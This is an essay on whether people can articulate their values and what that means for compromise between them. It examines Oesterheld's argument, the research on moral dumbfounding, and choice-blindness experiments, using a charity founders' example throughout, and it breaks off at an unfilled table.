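# Specifying and compromising on values that people cannot articulate

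## The argument that vague values permit only a vague compromise

People with different values often have to agree on one course of action, and to do that each side needs some idea of what the other wants. Suppose Ruth and Tom have founded a charity for a poor rural district. Ruth keeps arguing for clinics and Tom for free legal advice. When a donor gives them £200,000, they try to write down what the charity is for, and neither can. Ruth says health comes first, but last year she voted for a scholarship scheme over a cheaper vaccination drive, and she cannot explain why. Tom says he cares about dignity, but when Ruth asks how much dignity would outweigh a clinic, he cannot answer.

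An economist helping the founders would probably start with elicitation, which means finding out what someone values through methods such as questions, choices, ratings or interviews. The economist would try to find a utility function for each founder, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the founder prefers. Ruth's function might give 10 to two clinics, 7 to one clinic and one legal office, and 0 to two legal offices. These numbers rank the outcomes by her preference. On the standard reading, they also imply that she would choose the mixed plan over a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of two clinics and a 40 per cent chance of two legal offices, since the gamble is worth only 6 to her on average. Doubling all the numbers, or adding five to each, would not change the preferences they describe.

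With both functions, the economist could apply a formal compromise procedure, an explicit rule that takes information about each side's values and returns an agreement. Ruth and Tom cannot supply that information because they cannot articulate their values, that is, state them or the reasons for them in words. Someone else might still be able to specify those values, that is, describe them precisely enough to settle choices.

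### The passage and its four steps

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, doubts that people in this position should wait for a formal procedure. The paper is about superrational cooperation, in which agents cooperate, even without contact, because others who reason as they do will probably make the same choice. Its treatment of compromise is mostly mathematical. Oesterheld describes a game in which each player has a set of possible actions and a utility function, and looks for one compromise utility function that all the players could adopt.

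In a short section on rules of thumb, Oesterheld writes that a formal solution would be nice to have but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for cooperating in practice. It is unnecessary because "most people have intuitions about fairness that seem to suffice in most negotiations", including people who have never taken a course in game theory. It is insufficient because nobody will have a formal description of their collaborators' utility functions in the foreseeable future, "given that we cannot even formally describe our own goals". Oesterheld cites moral psychology in a footnote to support this last remark. Since any description of the collaborators' values will be vague and qualitative, the argument goes, the compromise must be vague and qualitative too.

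Written out as steps that evidence could bear on, the argument runs:

1. The reasons that people give for their moral judgements are post-hoc rationalisations: people produce them after reaching the judgement, and the reasons did not cause it.
2. So nobody can supply a formal description of their own values, let alone of someone else's.
3. So a compromise between such values must be vague and qualitative as well.
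4. Fairness intuitions, meaning unreasoned senses that a division or agreement is fair or unfair, suffice in most negotiations and can stand in for the formal procedure.

This version of the argument is tighter than Oesterheld's original. Oesterheld introduces the psychology with "for instance", so the claim about rationalisation is an illustration and perhaps not the only support for the claim about formal description. Whatever psychologists conclude about reasons, it would be hard to name a person whose utility function anyone has written out in full. Oesterheld also hedges the claim about fairness, saying that intuitions "seem" to suffice and that they may secure many of the benefits of cooperation rather than all of them.

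### Where the footnote's evidence comes from

The footnote attributes its main quotation to "Peter Levin", a name that is not in the paper's list of references. The words come from a blog post, *an alternative to Moral Foundations Theory*, by Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University. The quotation is accurate, but the footnote presents it as Levine's own view, when he is summarising what he takes to be the assumptions of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in order to contrast them with his own. Levine assumes instead that people can say meaningful things about moral philosophy when someone asks them open questions, and that they hold explicit reasons which tie their beliefs together.

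Levine had tried out his assumptions on 18 friends and colleagues. He asked them for the principles they aspire to live by, the truths about life that bear on their important choices, and the methods they trust for moral decisions. In interviews, each participant then linked their answers and explained the links, often in the form "I believe this because of that". The resulting maps held 20.7 ideas on average, nearly all of them connected to others. The participants also filled in a questionnaire by Haidt and colleagues that scores people on five broad moral concerns, including care, fairness and purity. Levine found no particular relationship between these scores and the maps. One woman, a liberal Catholic, had one of the highest purity scores in the group but volunteered no thoughts about purity.

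The pilot is tiny, and Levine chose people he knew. It can't settle the quarrel with Haidt, because a skilled rationaliser would also draw a well-connected map of reasons. But it does make it hard to believe that people have little to say about their values. Levine leaves open whether what they say predicts what they do.

The sentences in the footnote draw on the social intuitionist model, which Haidt (2001) proposed in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* against the view that people reason their way to moral judgements. Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of having searched for evidence or weighed it. Moral reasoning is conscious and goes in steps. In the model, an event triggers an intuition, which produces the judgement. The person looks for arguments only afterwards, and mostly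 for one side, as a lawyer does for a client. These arguments come from norms that the person's culture supplies. They can persuade other people, mainly by triggering new intuitions in them, but friends' judgements also sway people without any argument. Haidt adds that private thought shapes a judgement more rarely, when logic overrides a weak intuition or when imagining oneself in another person's place triggers a competing one. On this account, Ruth's "health comes first" may be something that people who run charities say rather than a report of what moved her.

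Haidt's claims are weaker than the footnote's. Haidt writes that moral reasoning is "usually" constructed after the fact and "rarely" the direct cause of judgement, but Levine's summary, which the footnote repeats, leaves out this qualification. Haidt offers the model as a plausible alternative, "not as an established fact", because much of the evidence came from research outside morality. The best-known moral evidence comes from interviews in which people held to a judgement while admitting they had no reason for it, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

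Haidt had more direct tests by the time of *The Righteous Mind* (2012), which the footnote cites. A *Book Review* of it on GreaterWrong describes two of them. People who had to remember a six-digit number made the same moral judgements as people who had to remember an easy one, and forcing people to wait ten seconds made no difference either. Haidt concluded that automatic processes are enough for moral judgement. These results are good evidence that people can make moral judgements without much deliberation, but they don't show whether the reasons people give afterwards misdescribe what they care about.

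The footnote's other quotation, "Individuals are often unable to access the causes of their moral judgments", is from *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011), an article by Jesse Graham, Haidt and four colleagues. The article contributed a questionnaire. North-Hager's news item of the same title, from Graham's university, reports that the team surveyed 35,000 self-identified liberals and conservatives to build a scale of human moral concerns. The quoted sentence appears on the article's third page, and a survey of this kind could hardly have tested it, so it looks like a premise of the research and not a finding. The method also fits poorly with Oesterheld's use of the quotation. Graham and colleagues assumed that people often cannot see why they judge as they do, but still measured their moral concerns numerically. A handful of scores falls far short of a utility function, but it describes people's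 values even if the reasons they give are not the true ones.

The footnote's last source, a chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), fits best. They argue that "people don't seem to know their own desires and values", that moral values are no easier to specify than other preferences, and that values as the brain encodes them are complex and changeable. However, they require severe precision because they have in mind an extremely powerful machine that would carry out its instructions to the letter, with no common sense to fill the gaps. Tom has common sense and could act on "mostly clinics, but never turn away a family facing eviction". Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that people's values might be simpler and easier to specify if people knew more and had the desires they want to have.

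### Unable to say, not knowing, and nothing to know

Values might be formally describable even if every moral reason that anyone gives were a rationalisation. Graham's sentence is about what causes judgements, whereas a utility function only assigns numbers to outcomes. Ruth could therefore be wrong about why she prefers clinics but right that she prefers them. Unreliable reasons do lend some support to the claim that values can't be described, because people normally use a person's stated reasons to predict how that person will judge a new case. Ruth and Tom will face choices that nobody has foreseen, and if Ruth's reasons are unreliable, Tom can't use them to predict what she will prefer.

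How much he loses depends on which of three conditions Ruth is in, and the argument runs them together.

She may be unable to say what she values even though her choices follow a steady pattern, much as fluent speakers of a language often cannot state its grammar. Tom or the economist could then work out the pattern by watching what she chooses. This would specify her values without her having to articulate them, and a formal procedure could use the result.

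Ruth may not know what she values, in which case she sincerely, and perhaps fluently, describes the wrong pattern. Muehlhauser and Helm write that people's knowledge of their own desires is like their knowledge of other people's, "inferred and often wrong". Her mistake also fits the strict sense of rationalisation in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, which excludes deliberate lies. In this sense, a person looks for a justification only after reaching a conclusion, but must at least for the moment accept that the justification supports the belief. An interview with Ruth would then produce a clear but false description, and the charity could reach a precise agreement about the wrong things. This is a different failure from vagueness and may be harder to notice, though her past votes could still correct the description.

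Or there may be no definite fact to know. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. Tom may have had no view on dignity against clinics until Ruth asked, and a different question might have led him to a different view. Muehlhauser and Helm also mention that individual people have incoherent preferences, which no single utility function can represent. If there is no number to uncover, better elicitation would have to help Tom construct one or leave the gap in place.

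Only this last condition supports the strong form of the claim about formal description. The footnote's quotations concern what people can report about the origins of their judgements, not this condition. A person may also move from one condition to another. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that after people act, they first invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then often adjust their real beliefs and desires to match. "Health comes first" could have been false of Ruth when she first said it and true a year later. Such a rationalisation is a fair guide to how she will vote next, even though it poorly explains why she voted as she did.

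### From vague values to a vague deal

People with vague values can still reach an exact compromise. Ruth and Tom could split the £200,000 equally, or take turns choosing a project. Both arrangements are exact, and neither requires a description of anyone's values. But Ruth and Tom would have no assurance that the deal is a good one. Half the money might not be enough for a working clinic or a working legal office, and they could only tell which exact agreement to prefer if they knew something about what each of them wants.

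Formal methods can also handle uncertainty about values. A few pages before the passage on heuristics, Oesterheld treats the players' utilities as uncertain quantities and works with averages. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) goes further and models the same kind of cooperation as a bargaining problem in which the parties are uncertain about one another's value systems. But a probability has to be assigned to something definite. If Ruth thinks it 70 per cent likely that Tom would trade one clinic for two legal offices, she can calculate with that. If all she has is the word "dignity", someone must first invent the candidate trades, which brings the vagueness back.

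Oesterheld proposes informal rules instead of a formula. If a resource is mildly useful to you and very valuable to another prominent value system, it should serve the other one. Where supporters of opposed views are about equal in number or resources, neither side should spend on the dispute. People should prefer projects that serve many values at once, and give most weight to whoever has most at stake. Ruth and Tom could use all of these rules right away, but the rules also require information. To tell that an empty building is mildly useful to Ruth's aims and very valuable to Tom's, they have to compare the strength of two people's values, which is much of what they could not do when they tried to write the charity's purpose. The rules require rougher comparisons than a utility function would, and the case for them depends on rough comparisons being good enough.

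Oesterheld cites no evidence that fairness intuitions suffice in most negotiations, and the footnote's own sources give mixed support. Graham told North-Hager that "no one wants to find the middle ground between good and evil", because people treat moral concerns as principles that they should not compromise. Graham was talking about party politics, though, and two founders who like each other have better prospects than two parties. Haidt thinks well of intuition in general, calling it quick and "generally quite accurate", but also cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron on people who got poor or even disastrous results by following their moral intuitions in public policy. If a sense of fairness is itself a moral intuition, then Ruth's and Tom's may also differ. Ruth might feel that an equal split is fair, and Tom that the money should go where the need is greatest. They would then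 have a second disagreement to settle, and Haidt expects argument to have little effect between people who start from strong and opposed intuitions, except perhaps to push them further apart.

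## Interviews in which people try to justify their moral judgements

The interviews that gave moral dumbfounding its name never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) reported them in *Moral dumbfounding*, a paper from the psychology department at Lund University. McHugh (2018) points out in a doctoral thesis, *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!” Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, that the direct evidence for this much-cited phenomenon had come from that one study, which had a final sample of 30 people.

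The participants were undergraduates at the University of Virginia. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister on holiday in France decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked whether this was OK and then argued against anyone who said no. If participants mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer brought up the contraception. If they feared emotional damage or cited disgust, the interviewer replied that no harm had been done or that an act is not wrong merely because it is disgusting. Approval rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent at the end, an increase of about four people. Many of the others finished by saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

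The interviewer also gave participants a story about a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats flesh from a donated corpse, and asked them to drink juice that a sterilised cockroach had touched. For comparison, the interviewer included a dilemma that people usually find easy to argue about, in which a man called Heinz steals a drug to save his dying wife. Participants made significantly more bare declarations, such as "it's just wrong", about the siblings than about Heinz. This fits Haidt's intuitionist model, according to which people would usually keep their judgements even after their reasons were rebutted.

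Approval rose from 20 to 32 per cent, so 68 per cent of participants still disapproved. Not all of them were necessarily dumbfounded, since some may have kept disapproving because they found the interviewer's replies unconvincing.

### Whether participants believed that nobody was harmed

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most participants had never accepted the story's happy ending. They gave the story to 24 students and asked how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or the people close to them.

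The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, following the 2000 method with some changes. Participants could choose reasons from a printed list, add their own, or choose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Of the 21 who disapproved, 19 heard a speech explaining why no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their judgement, but they gave up most of their reasons. The average number of listed reasons per disapproving participant fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 chose the "no strong reason" statement at some point. By the original standard, these participants appeared dumbfounded.

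Yet the interview had hardly changed what people believed, though it had changed what they were willing to say. When Royzman and colleagues asked the same 21 participants whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all of them said no. The researchers pointed out the contradiction to 17 participants, who all agreed that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to do so, or had thought the interviewer wanted them to answer as if no harm were possible. Participants also dropped reasons that had nothing to do with actual harm. Of the ten who had said that incest breaks a moral rule, seven still said later that they had no strong reason.

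In a third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason left for their judgement. Over several weeks, 53 students judged the siblings' behaviour, said whether they believed it was harmless, and chose between two principles: that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone is harmed, or that it is wrong in any case. Only 14 students both believed the act was harmless and held that harmless norm-breaking is acceptable. Ten of these approved of the siblings' behaviour, which left four to interview. One withdrew her disapproval, one changed her mind about the principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The last kept his disapproval and could not or would not resolve its conflict with his other answers. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, which is not significantly different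 from zero.

That estimate depends heavily on which people one counts. Most of the 53 had a reason available or approved of the act, so they couldn't have been dumbfounded however they behaved under questioning. Only three sincerely condemned the siblings and had neither reason available, and one of them persisted. The study is therefore good evidence that people seldom condemn an act without having some reason, but three people are far too few to show what happens when people have none.

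People can also have a reason for a judgement without having judged because of it. Doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted disapproval better than disgust did, which seems to be evidence against the idea that disgust drives the judgement. But Royzman and colleagues accept that people may first decide that the act is wrong and then infer that it is harmful. Their belief in harm would then be sincere but still a post-hoc rationalisation. Haidt could therefore be right that the judgement comes before the reasons, even though nobody would be dumbfounded.

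Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that people can condemn the siblings for risking harm, even if they accept that no harm resulted. People similarly condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because the driver put others at risk. In a first experiment with 238 people, the researchers softened the story by making the couple first cousins. The more likely participants thought it was that the act could have had harmful consequences, the more wrong they judged it (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation was 0.42 for the story about eating human flesh. In later experiments, perceived risk, disgust and condemnation rose together, so the known link between disgust and condemnation might partly reflect perceived risk.

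Here too, correlations don't show the direction of influence, so Stanley and colleagues ran an experiment in which they drew people's attention to harms that could have happened but didn't. Even brief reflection on these harms made people's judgements harsher. Raising a risk can therefore change a moral judgement, but this doesn't show that the students in Virginia had thought about risk before they condemned the siblings.

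### Agreeing with a reason, stating it and applying it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues published the main reply, *Reasons or rationalizations*, in 2020. They object to Royzman's team excluding anyone who agreed with a suitable reason when shown one. They give the example of Pat, who turns down a swim because changing and drying off is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, Pat says "Yeah exactly!" He endorses the crowd as a reason, although it played no part in his decision.

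Before accepting that a judgement rests on a reason, McHugh and colleagues also wanted the person to be able to state the reason without prompting and to apply it in other cases. They presented the sibling story in an online questionnaire to three samples. Participants judged the act, typed their reasons and read counterarguments. They were then asked how anything could be wrong with behaviour that had harmed nobody. They could answer that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted only the last answer as dumbfounded. They did not count typing "it's just wrong", although Haidt's team had treated such declarations as a sign of dumbfounding.

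The table gives the share of dumbfounded answers under each rule for deciding who is eligible.

| Sample | Everyone | Excluding anyone who endorsed a reason | Excluding only those who endorsed and stated it | Also requiring consistent use of the harm reason before excluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 people | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) | not tested |
| 111 people | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 10 of 73 (14%) |
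| 502 people | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

McHugh and colleagues have a good argument that endorsement alone is a poor guide. In each sample, more than half of the people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had endorsed one of the reasons for condemning it.

McHugh and colleagues' own tests have problems in the other direction. To show that they applied the harm reason consistently, participants had to condemn boxing, contact sports such as rugby, and any activity that could harm the people taking part. Only one of the 111 people in the second sample stated, endorsed and consistently applied it. But someone can consistently think that two boxers may risk a broken nose and that a brother and sister should not risk their relationship. McHugh and colleagues accept that narrower principles about harm might guide people. Requiring people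 to state a reason is also a problem if the aim is to find out whether they have reasons they can't state, because anyone who is moved by a reason but fails to type it is still counted as lacking one.

The two teams' results are closer than their conclusions. Excluding everyone who had endorsed a reason left 84 of the 502 people in the largest sample, and nine of them gave a dumbfounded answer. That is 11 per cent of the 84 but only 1.8 per cent of the full sample, almost the same as Royzman's one in 53. The match is rough, because Royzman's figure came after interviews in which people could revise their answers. McHugh and colleagues criticize those interviews, with some justification. Four of the 53 students had qualified as dumbfounded beforehand, which is significantly more than none, and the interviewers then pressed those four to be consistent. If social pressure can produce dumbfounding,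 this pressure could also have removed it.

The online format weakens one part of Royzman's account. Nearly a fifth of each sample said they couldn't think of a reason even though no interviewer was present, so politeness towards an interviewer can't be the whole explanation. But participants still read that no harm had occurred, and some may have concluded, as Royzman's students did, that they could no longer give reasons about harm.

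The teams also disagree about declarations such as "incest is fundamentally wrong". McHugh and colleagues hold that this repeats the judgement without supporting it. Royzman and colleagues treat it as a loosely worded rule, and found that people who wrote such things were more likely to say elsewhere that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when nobody suffers. When the researchers asked people who took that view for a deeper reason, about 71 per cent appealed to bad consequences for people in general. The disagreement matters less to anyone who wants to specify another person's values, because "never between siblings" describes the person's view precisely and predicts how they will judge similar cases, even though it is a poor justification.

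### Other stories and other countries

*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of online lecture notes, raises a different objection to Royzman's studies. The 2000 study compared stories to test the prediction that people would be short of reasons more often when judging harmless but shocking acts than when judging ordinary dilemmas. Royzman and colleagues used only the sibling story, so they did not test this prediction.

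Later data count against the prediction. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave several stories to students in China, to Indian graduates and students, and to a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. They again counted people as dumbfounded only if they chose "it's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Half of the 42 people in the first Chinese group, who read four stories, gave a dumbfounded answer at least once, as did 49 per cent of the 181 Indian participants and 39 per cent of the 253 in the mixed group. Rates for single stories ranged from about 9 to 38 per cent. The highest came from a second Chinese group of 123 people, who read only the story about eating human flesh.

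In the Chinese group that read all four stories and in the Indian sample, the harmless taboo stories did not produce reliably more dumbfounding than the ordinary dilemmas. In the Indian and mixed samples, the story that stumped the most people was about somebody pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Among the Indian participants, 26 per cent said that this was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason.

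This result is odd if the answer means that no reason exists. The man on the bridge dies, and almost anyone could give the reason "you may not kill him". These participants had just read arguments against the usual objections, so they may have meant that they could think of no reason that survived those arguments. The researchers accept that some people who chose this answer may have started with reasons and given them up after reading the counterarguments, but still count them as dumbfounded. That is a fair use of the word, but it describes how people fare in a debate, which doesn't establish whether they had a reason when they first made the judgement.

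These studies extended the evidence beyond Western participants, but not very far. All the participants had links to universities, those outside China answered in English, and many in the mixed sample probably lived outside their home countries. The studies also left out the questions about harm and norms that Royzman's team had used to exclude participants who had reasons for their judgements. The rates from China, India and the Middle East are therefore most comparable to the "everyone" column above, and they don't answer Royzman's main objection.

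Whether people can give a reason also depends on what else they are doing. In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) tested a preregistered prediction in an experiment with 1,686 participants. Doing a second mental task made people less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, but did not change their judgements. According to the lecture notes, the experiment was inconclusive for the sibling story. Haidt would expect the judgements to stay the same, but if being busy can stop people from giving a reason, some of those who fail to give one would have done so if they had been less busy.

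### Principles that people follow but cannot state

A more revealing method starts with the judgements. The researcher writes pairs of stories that differ in one respect, checks whether people judge them differently, and asks them to explain any difference in their judgements. If they can't, the researcher at least knows which difference between the stories they failed to mention.

In 2006, Cushman, Young and Hauser asked people to justify moral judgements involving three principles. The first is that harm caused by action is worse than harm caused by inaction, the second is that harm is worse as the means to a goal than as a foreseen side effect, and the third is that harm is worse when it involves physical contact with the victim. People's judgements followed all three. When they explained their judgements, they generally appealed to the principles about action and contact, but usually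 not to the one about means and side effects. So whether people know the principle behind a judgement depends on the principle, even among these three, which all concern harm.

Hauser and colleagues (2007) focused on the difference between means and side effects, using a large online sample. Again, people's judgements fitted the principle, but most people could not give a justification that accounted for the pattern. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi system moral psychology*, describe people's inability to articulate a rational basis for strong convictions as a central motivation for theories that treat moral judgement as rapid and unconscious.

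A large replication has since tested half of the 2007 study's claim. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated many psychology experiments in many places, compared judgements of someone who diverts a runaway train, so that it kills one person instead of five, with judgements of someone who pushes a man in front of it to save five. FORRT's *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The difference in how permissible people judged the two acts was in the predicted direction and very large, at 1.35 standard deviations, but smaller than the original 2.50. Klein and colleagues did not repeat the part in which people had to justify their judgements, so the finding that most people can't do this still rests on the original work.

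Another weakness of comparing diverting with pushing is that the man who is pushed dies both as a means to saving the others and through physical contact. A participant who says that pushing someone is worse than pulling a lever may be giving the true cause of the judgement, even though a researcher looking for the principle about means would mark the answer as insufficient.

If the original finding holds, it is evidence against the view that people can report what drives their moral judgements. But it also counts against inferring that a principle can't be described because the people who follow it can't state it. The researchers described a principle precisely enough to predict which of two acts people would condemn, without relying on the participants' explanations. They were describing a tendency across many people, though, which is much easier than describing everything that one person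 values. Still, the participants were more like speakers who can't state their grammar than like people with no settled view.

The dumbfounding studies contain similar evidence, though the dispute over reasons has somewhat obscured it. In Royzman's interviews, people gave up most of their reasons but kept all their judgements. In the three online samples of 2020, only 8 of 110 people, 15 of 111 and 42 of 502 changed their verdict on the siblings after reading the counterarguments. Another person can take a judgement into account if it holds steady while the stated reasons for it fall away. But an hour of questioning is a short test, and the participants may just have been refusing to back down.

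Asking people for reasons may change their judgements. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences. An interviewer who asks Ruth to defend her preference for clinics could therefore make her attend more to rules than she would when voting on a grant. If Tom rebuts her reasons until she admits that she has none left, she may still be moved by one that she withdrew to end the argument, or by one that she never managed to put into words. Tom would know that she still wants the clinics, but not how much she would give up to get them. He needs to know this to find a compromise, and none of these interviews measured it.

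## Experiments that secretly change people's answers or their surroundings

Tom can't check whether Ruth's explanation for favouring clinics describes what moved her. The interviewers who questioned people about the siblings had the same problem. Experimenters can get round this by asking people to explain an answer they never gave. The reasons people offer can't have caused that answer, because they gave a different one.

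Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published the first experiment of this kind in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one instead. People reported the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of cases. Otherwise, they usually explained why they had preferred a face that they had turned down. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people accept, and often defend, a choice or opinion that somebody has secretly swapped for the opposite of their own.

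### Reversing moral opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the same idea to moral opinions. They approached people in a park, and 160 agreed to fill in a two-page survey on a clipboard, rating statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The rest rated positions on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether mass surveillance of email to fight crime and terrorism should be illegal.

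Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing the same statements with their meaning reversed, next to the participant's original ratings. Someone who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance would now find a 9 beside permitting it. The experimenter asked participants to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three now meant the opposite of what the person had said. To rule out misunderstanding, the experimenter also summed up each answer in a question, such as "so you do agree that...?"

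Participants corrected 34 per cent of the reversed principles on the spot, and claimed afterwards to have sensed something wrong with another 11 per cent. For reversed statements about current issues, the figures were 49 and 1 per cent. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Three independent raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. All three agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their own earlier view at least once.

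Indifference doesn't explain much of this. The researchers left out answers at the midpoint of the scale, and the reversals that people accepted had moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points. People caught more reversals when their ratings were more extreme, but they still missed 31 per cent of those at the ends of the scale. Extreme ratings also moved furthest when the statement changed, which may partly explain why people caught more of these reversals. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong in general caught no more reversals than anyone else.

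The reasons people gave for a reversed answer were post-hoc rationalisations. This is the clearest evidence so far that people can produce such reasons about moral questions, and it doesn't depend on an interviewer wearing them down. It doesn't show how many of their ordinary reasons are also rationalisations, because a person who can improvise a defence of an answer she never gave may still know why she gave her real one. But a listener would struggle to tell the two kinds of reason apart. The raters' guesses about where a speaker stood matched the displayed rating at least as well for reversed answers (a correlation of 0.71) as for untouched ones (0.59). So if Ruth argues fluently for clinics, that doesn't show she has always wanted them.

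Although the experiment supports Haidt's view of reasons, Hall and colleagues point out that it casts some doubt on his view of intuitions. If people judge moral questions by a quick feeling of right or wrong, the reversed statement should have felt wrong as soon as they read it.

McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, later reversed people's answers about their religious beliefs, including belief in life after death. In three studies, a substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reversals, and religious people were no less likely than atheists to notice them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested 50 people on the sort of paid task that supplies training data for AI chatbots. They picked the better of two AI answers, and were then sometimes shown the other answer as their choice and asked to justify it. They failed to report 91 per cent of 200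 swaps. These people had no stake in the answers and could not see the two side by side, so the figure is a poor guide to how people treat their convictions. However, some people who reported nothing wrong wrote justifications that described the answer they had originally picked.

### Noticing a swap and keeping quiet

In most of these studies, the researchers infer that people who did not mention a swap did not notice it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments at the University of Tübingen that tested this inference. In the first, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs and chose the one they thought had scored higher in a competition. In 8 of the 30 trials, the computer then displayed the other photograph for five seconds before asking them to explain their choice. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers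 told them about the swaps and gave them a sheet showing all 30 pairs. The participants correctly marked about five in six of the swaps they had not objected to, and wrongly marked fewer than one pair each on average.

Ten of the 41 had never objected. Nine of those ten said they had assumed that the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had still given reasons for choosing them.

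The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. Pupils widened more on swapped trials than on unswapped ones, whether or not the person objected. The same thing happened in the second experiment, in which 23 people chose between women's faces, although this time they could later pick out only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. In that experiment, pupils widened reliably even for swaps that people reported neither during the experiment nor afterwards. This effect was not reliable in the first experiment, where the researchers had only 16 such trials to analyse.

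The sheet of photographs is good evidence that people noticed most swaps between distinctive pictures. For faces, the evidence depends more on pupil widening, which shows only that people reacted to something. Hall, Johansson and others saw similar widening in an earlier experiment and suggested that it came from mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap.

If people notice the change and play along, their explanations are not strictly rationalisations, because a rationaliser must at least briefly accept the reason they give. They would be more like the students who told Royzman's team that they had withdrawn their reasons because the interviewer seemed to want them to.

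Whether people speak up also depends on whom they would blame for a mistake. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues had 77 students choose between faces on a computer. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the task, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted self-assured with one group and told the other that he didn't really know how to deal with such errors. On the next swap, 44 per cent of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the competent one and 13 per cent of the third group, whose computer never failed. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed reliably.

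Marchant and colleagues found a similar short-lived effect when an actor in the waiting room criticized the laboratory, and a smaller one when they changed the welcome message in an online version with 442 people. In both follow-ups, doubts about the researchers also made people slightly more likely to report swaps that never happened. So people probably became more willing to blame the experiment, not just better at remembering what they had chosen. Even after meeting the incompetent researcher, more than half of the students did not report the next swap.

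The swaps in these two papers all involved photographs, not moral opinions. The Tübingen researchers accept that their results may not fully carry over to studies that use magic tricks, though they expect some silent noticing there too. Silent noticing seems to explain less of the moral survey's results. When the Tübingen researchers told their participants about the swaps, everyone who answered the question claimed to have noticed something. When Hall and colleagues showed people in the park how the slip worked and asked a similar question, they heard few such claims, especially about the current issues. The people in the park could also easily object without accusing anybody by saying that they must have misread the statement, and many did.

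Forgetting is another possible explanation. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed nearly 41 per cent of the changes, and the researchers concluded that poor memory alone could not account for this. A person rating a moral statement hardly needs to remember her rating, because she can read the statement again and ask herself whether she agrees. People who defended a reversed answer either didn't ask themselves this or reached no clear answer.

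### What a swapped answer does to later opinions

The people in the park learned about the trick within minutes, so that study could not show whether their opinions had changed. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues kept the trick secret for a week in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They analysed the answers of 140 people in one experiment at Lund University and 232 in a second. Participants rated 12 political proposals from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out and confirm these answers, while the other half also had to explain them. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

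Participants accepted about half of the swaps. The table gives the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's first answer.

| When people rated again | Accepted the swap | Corrected the swap | No swap |
|---|---|---|---|
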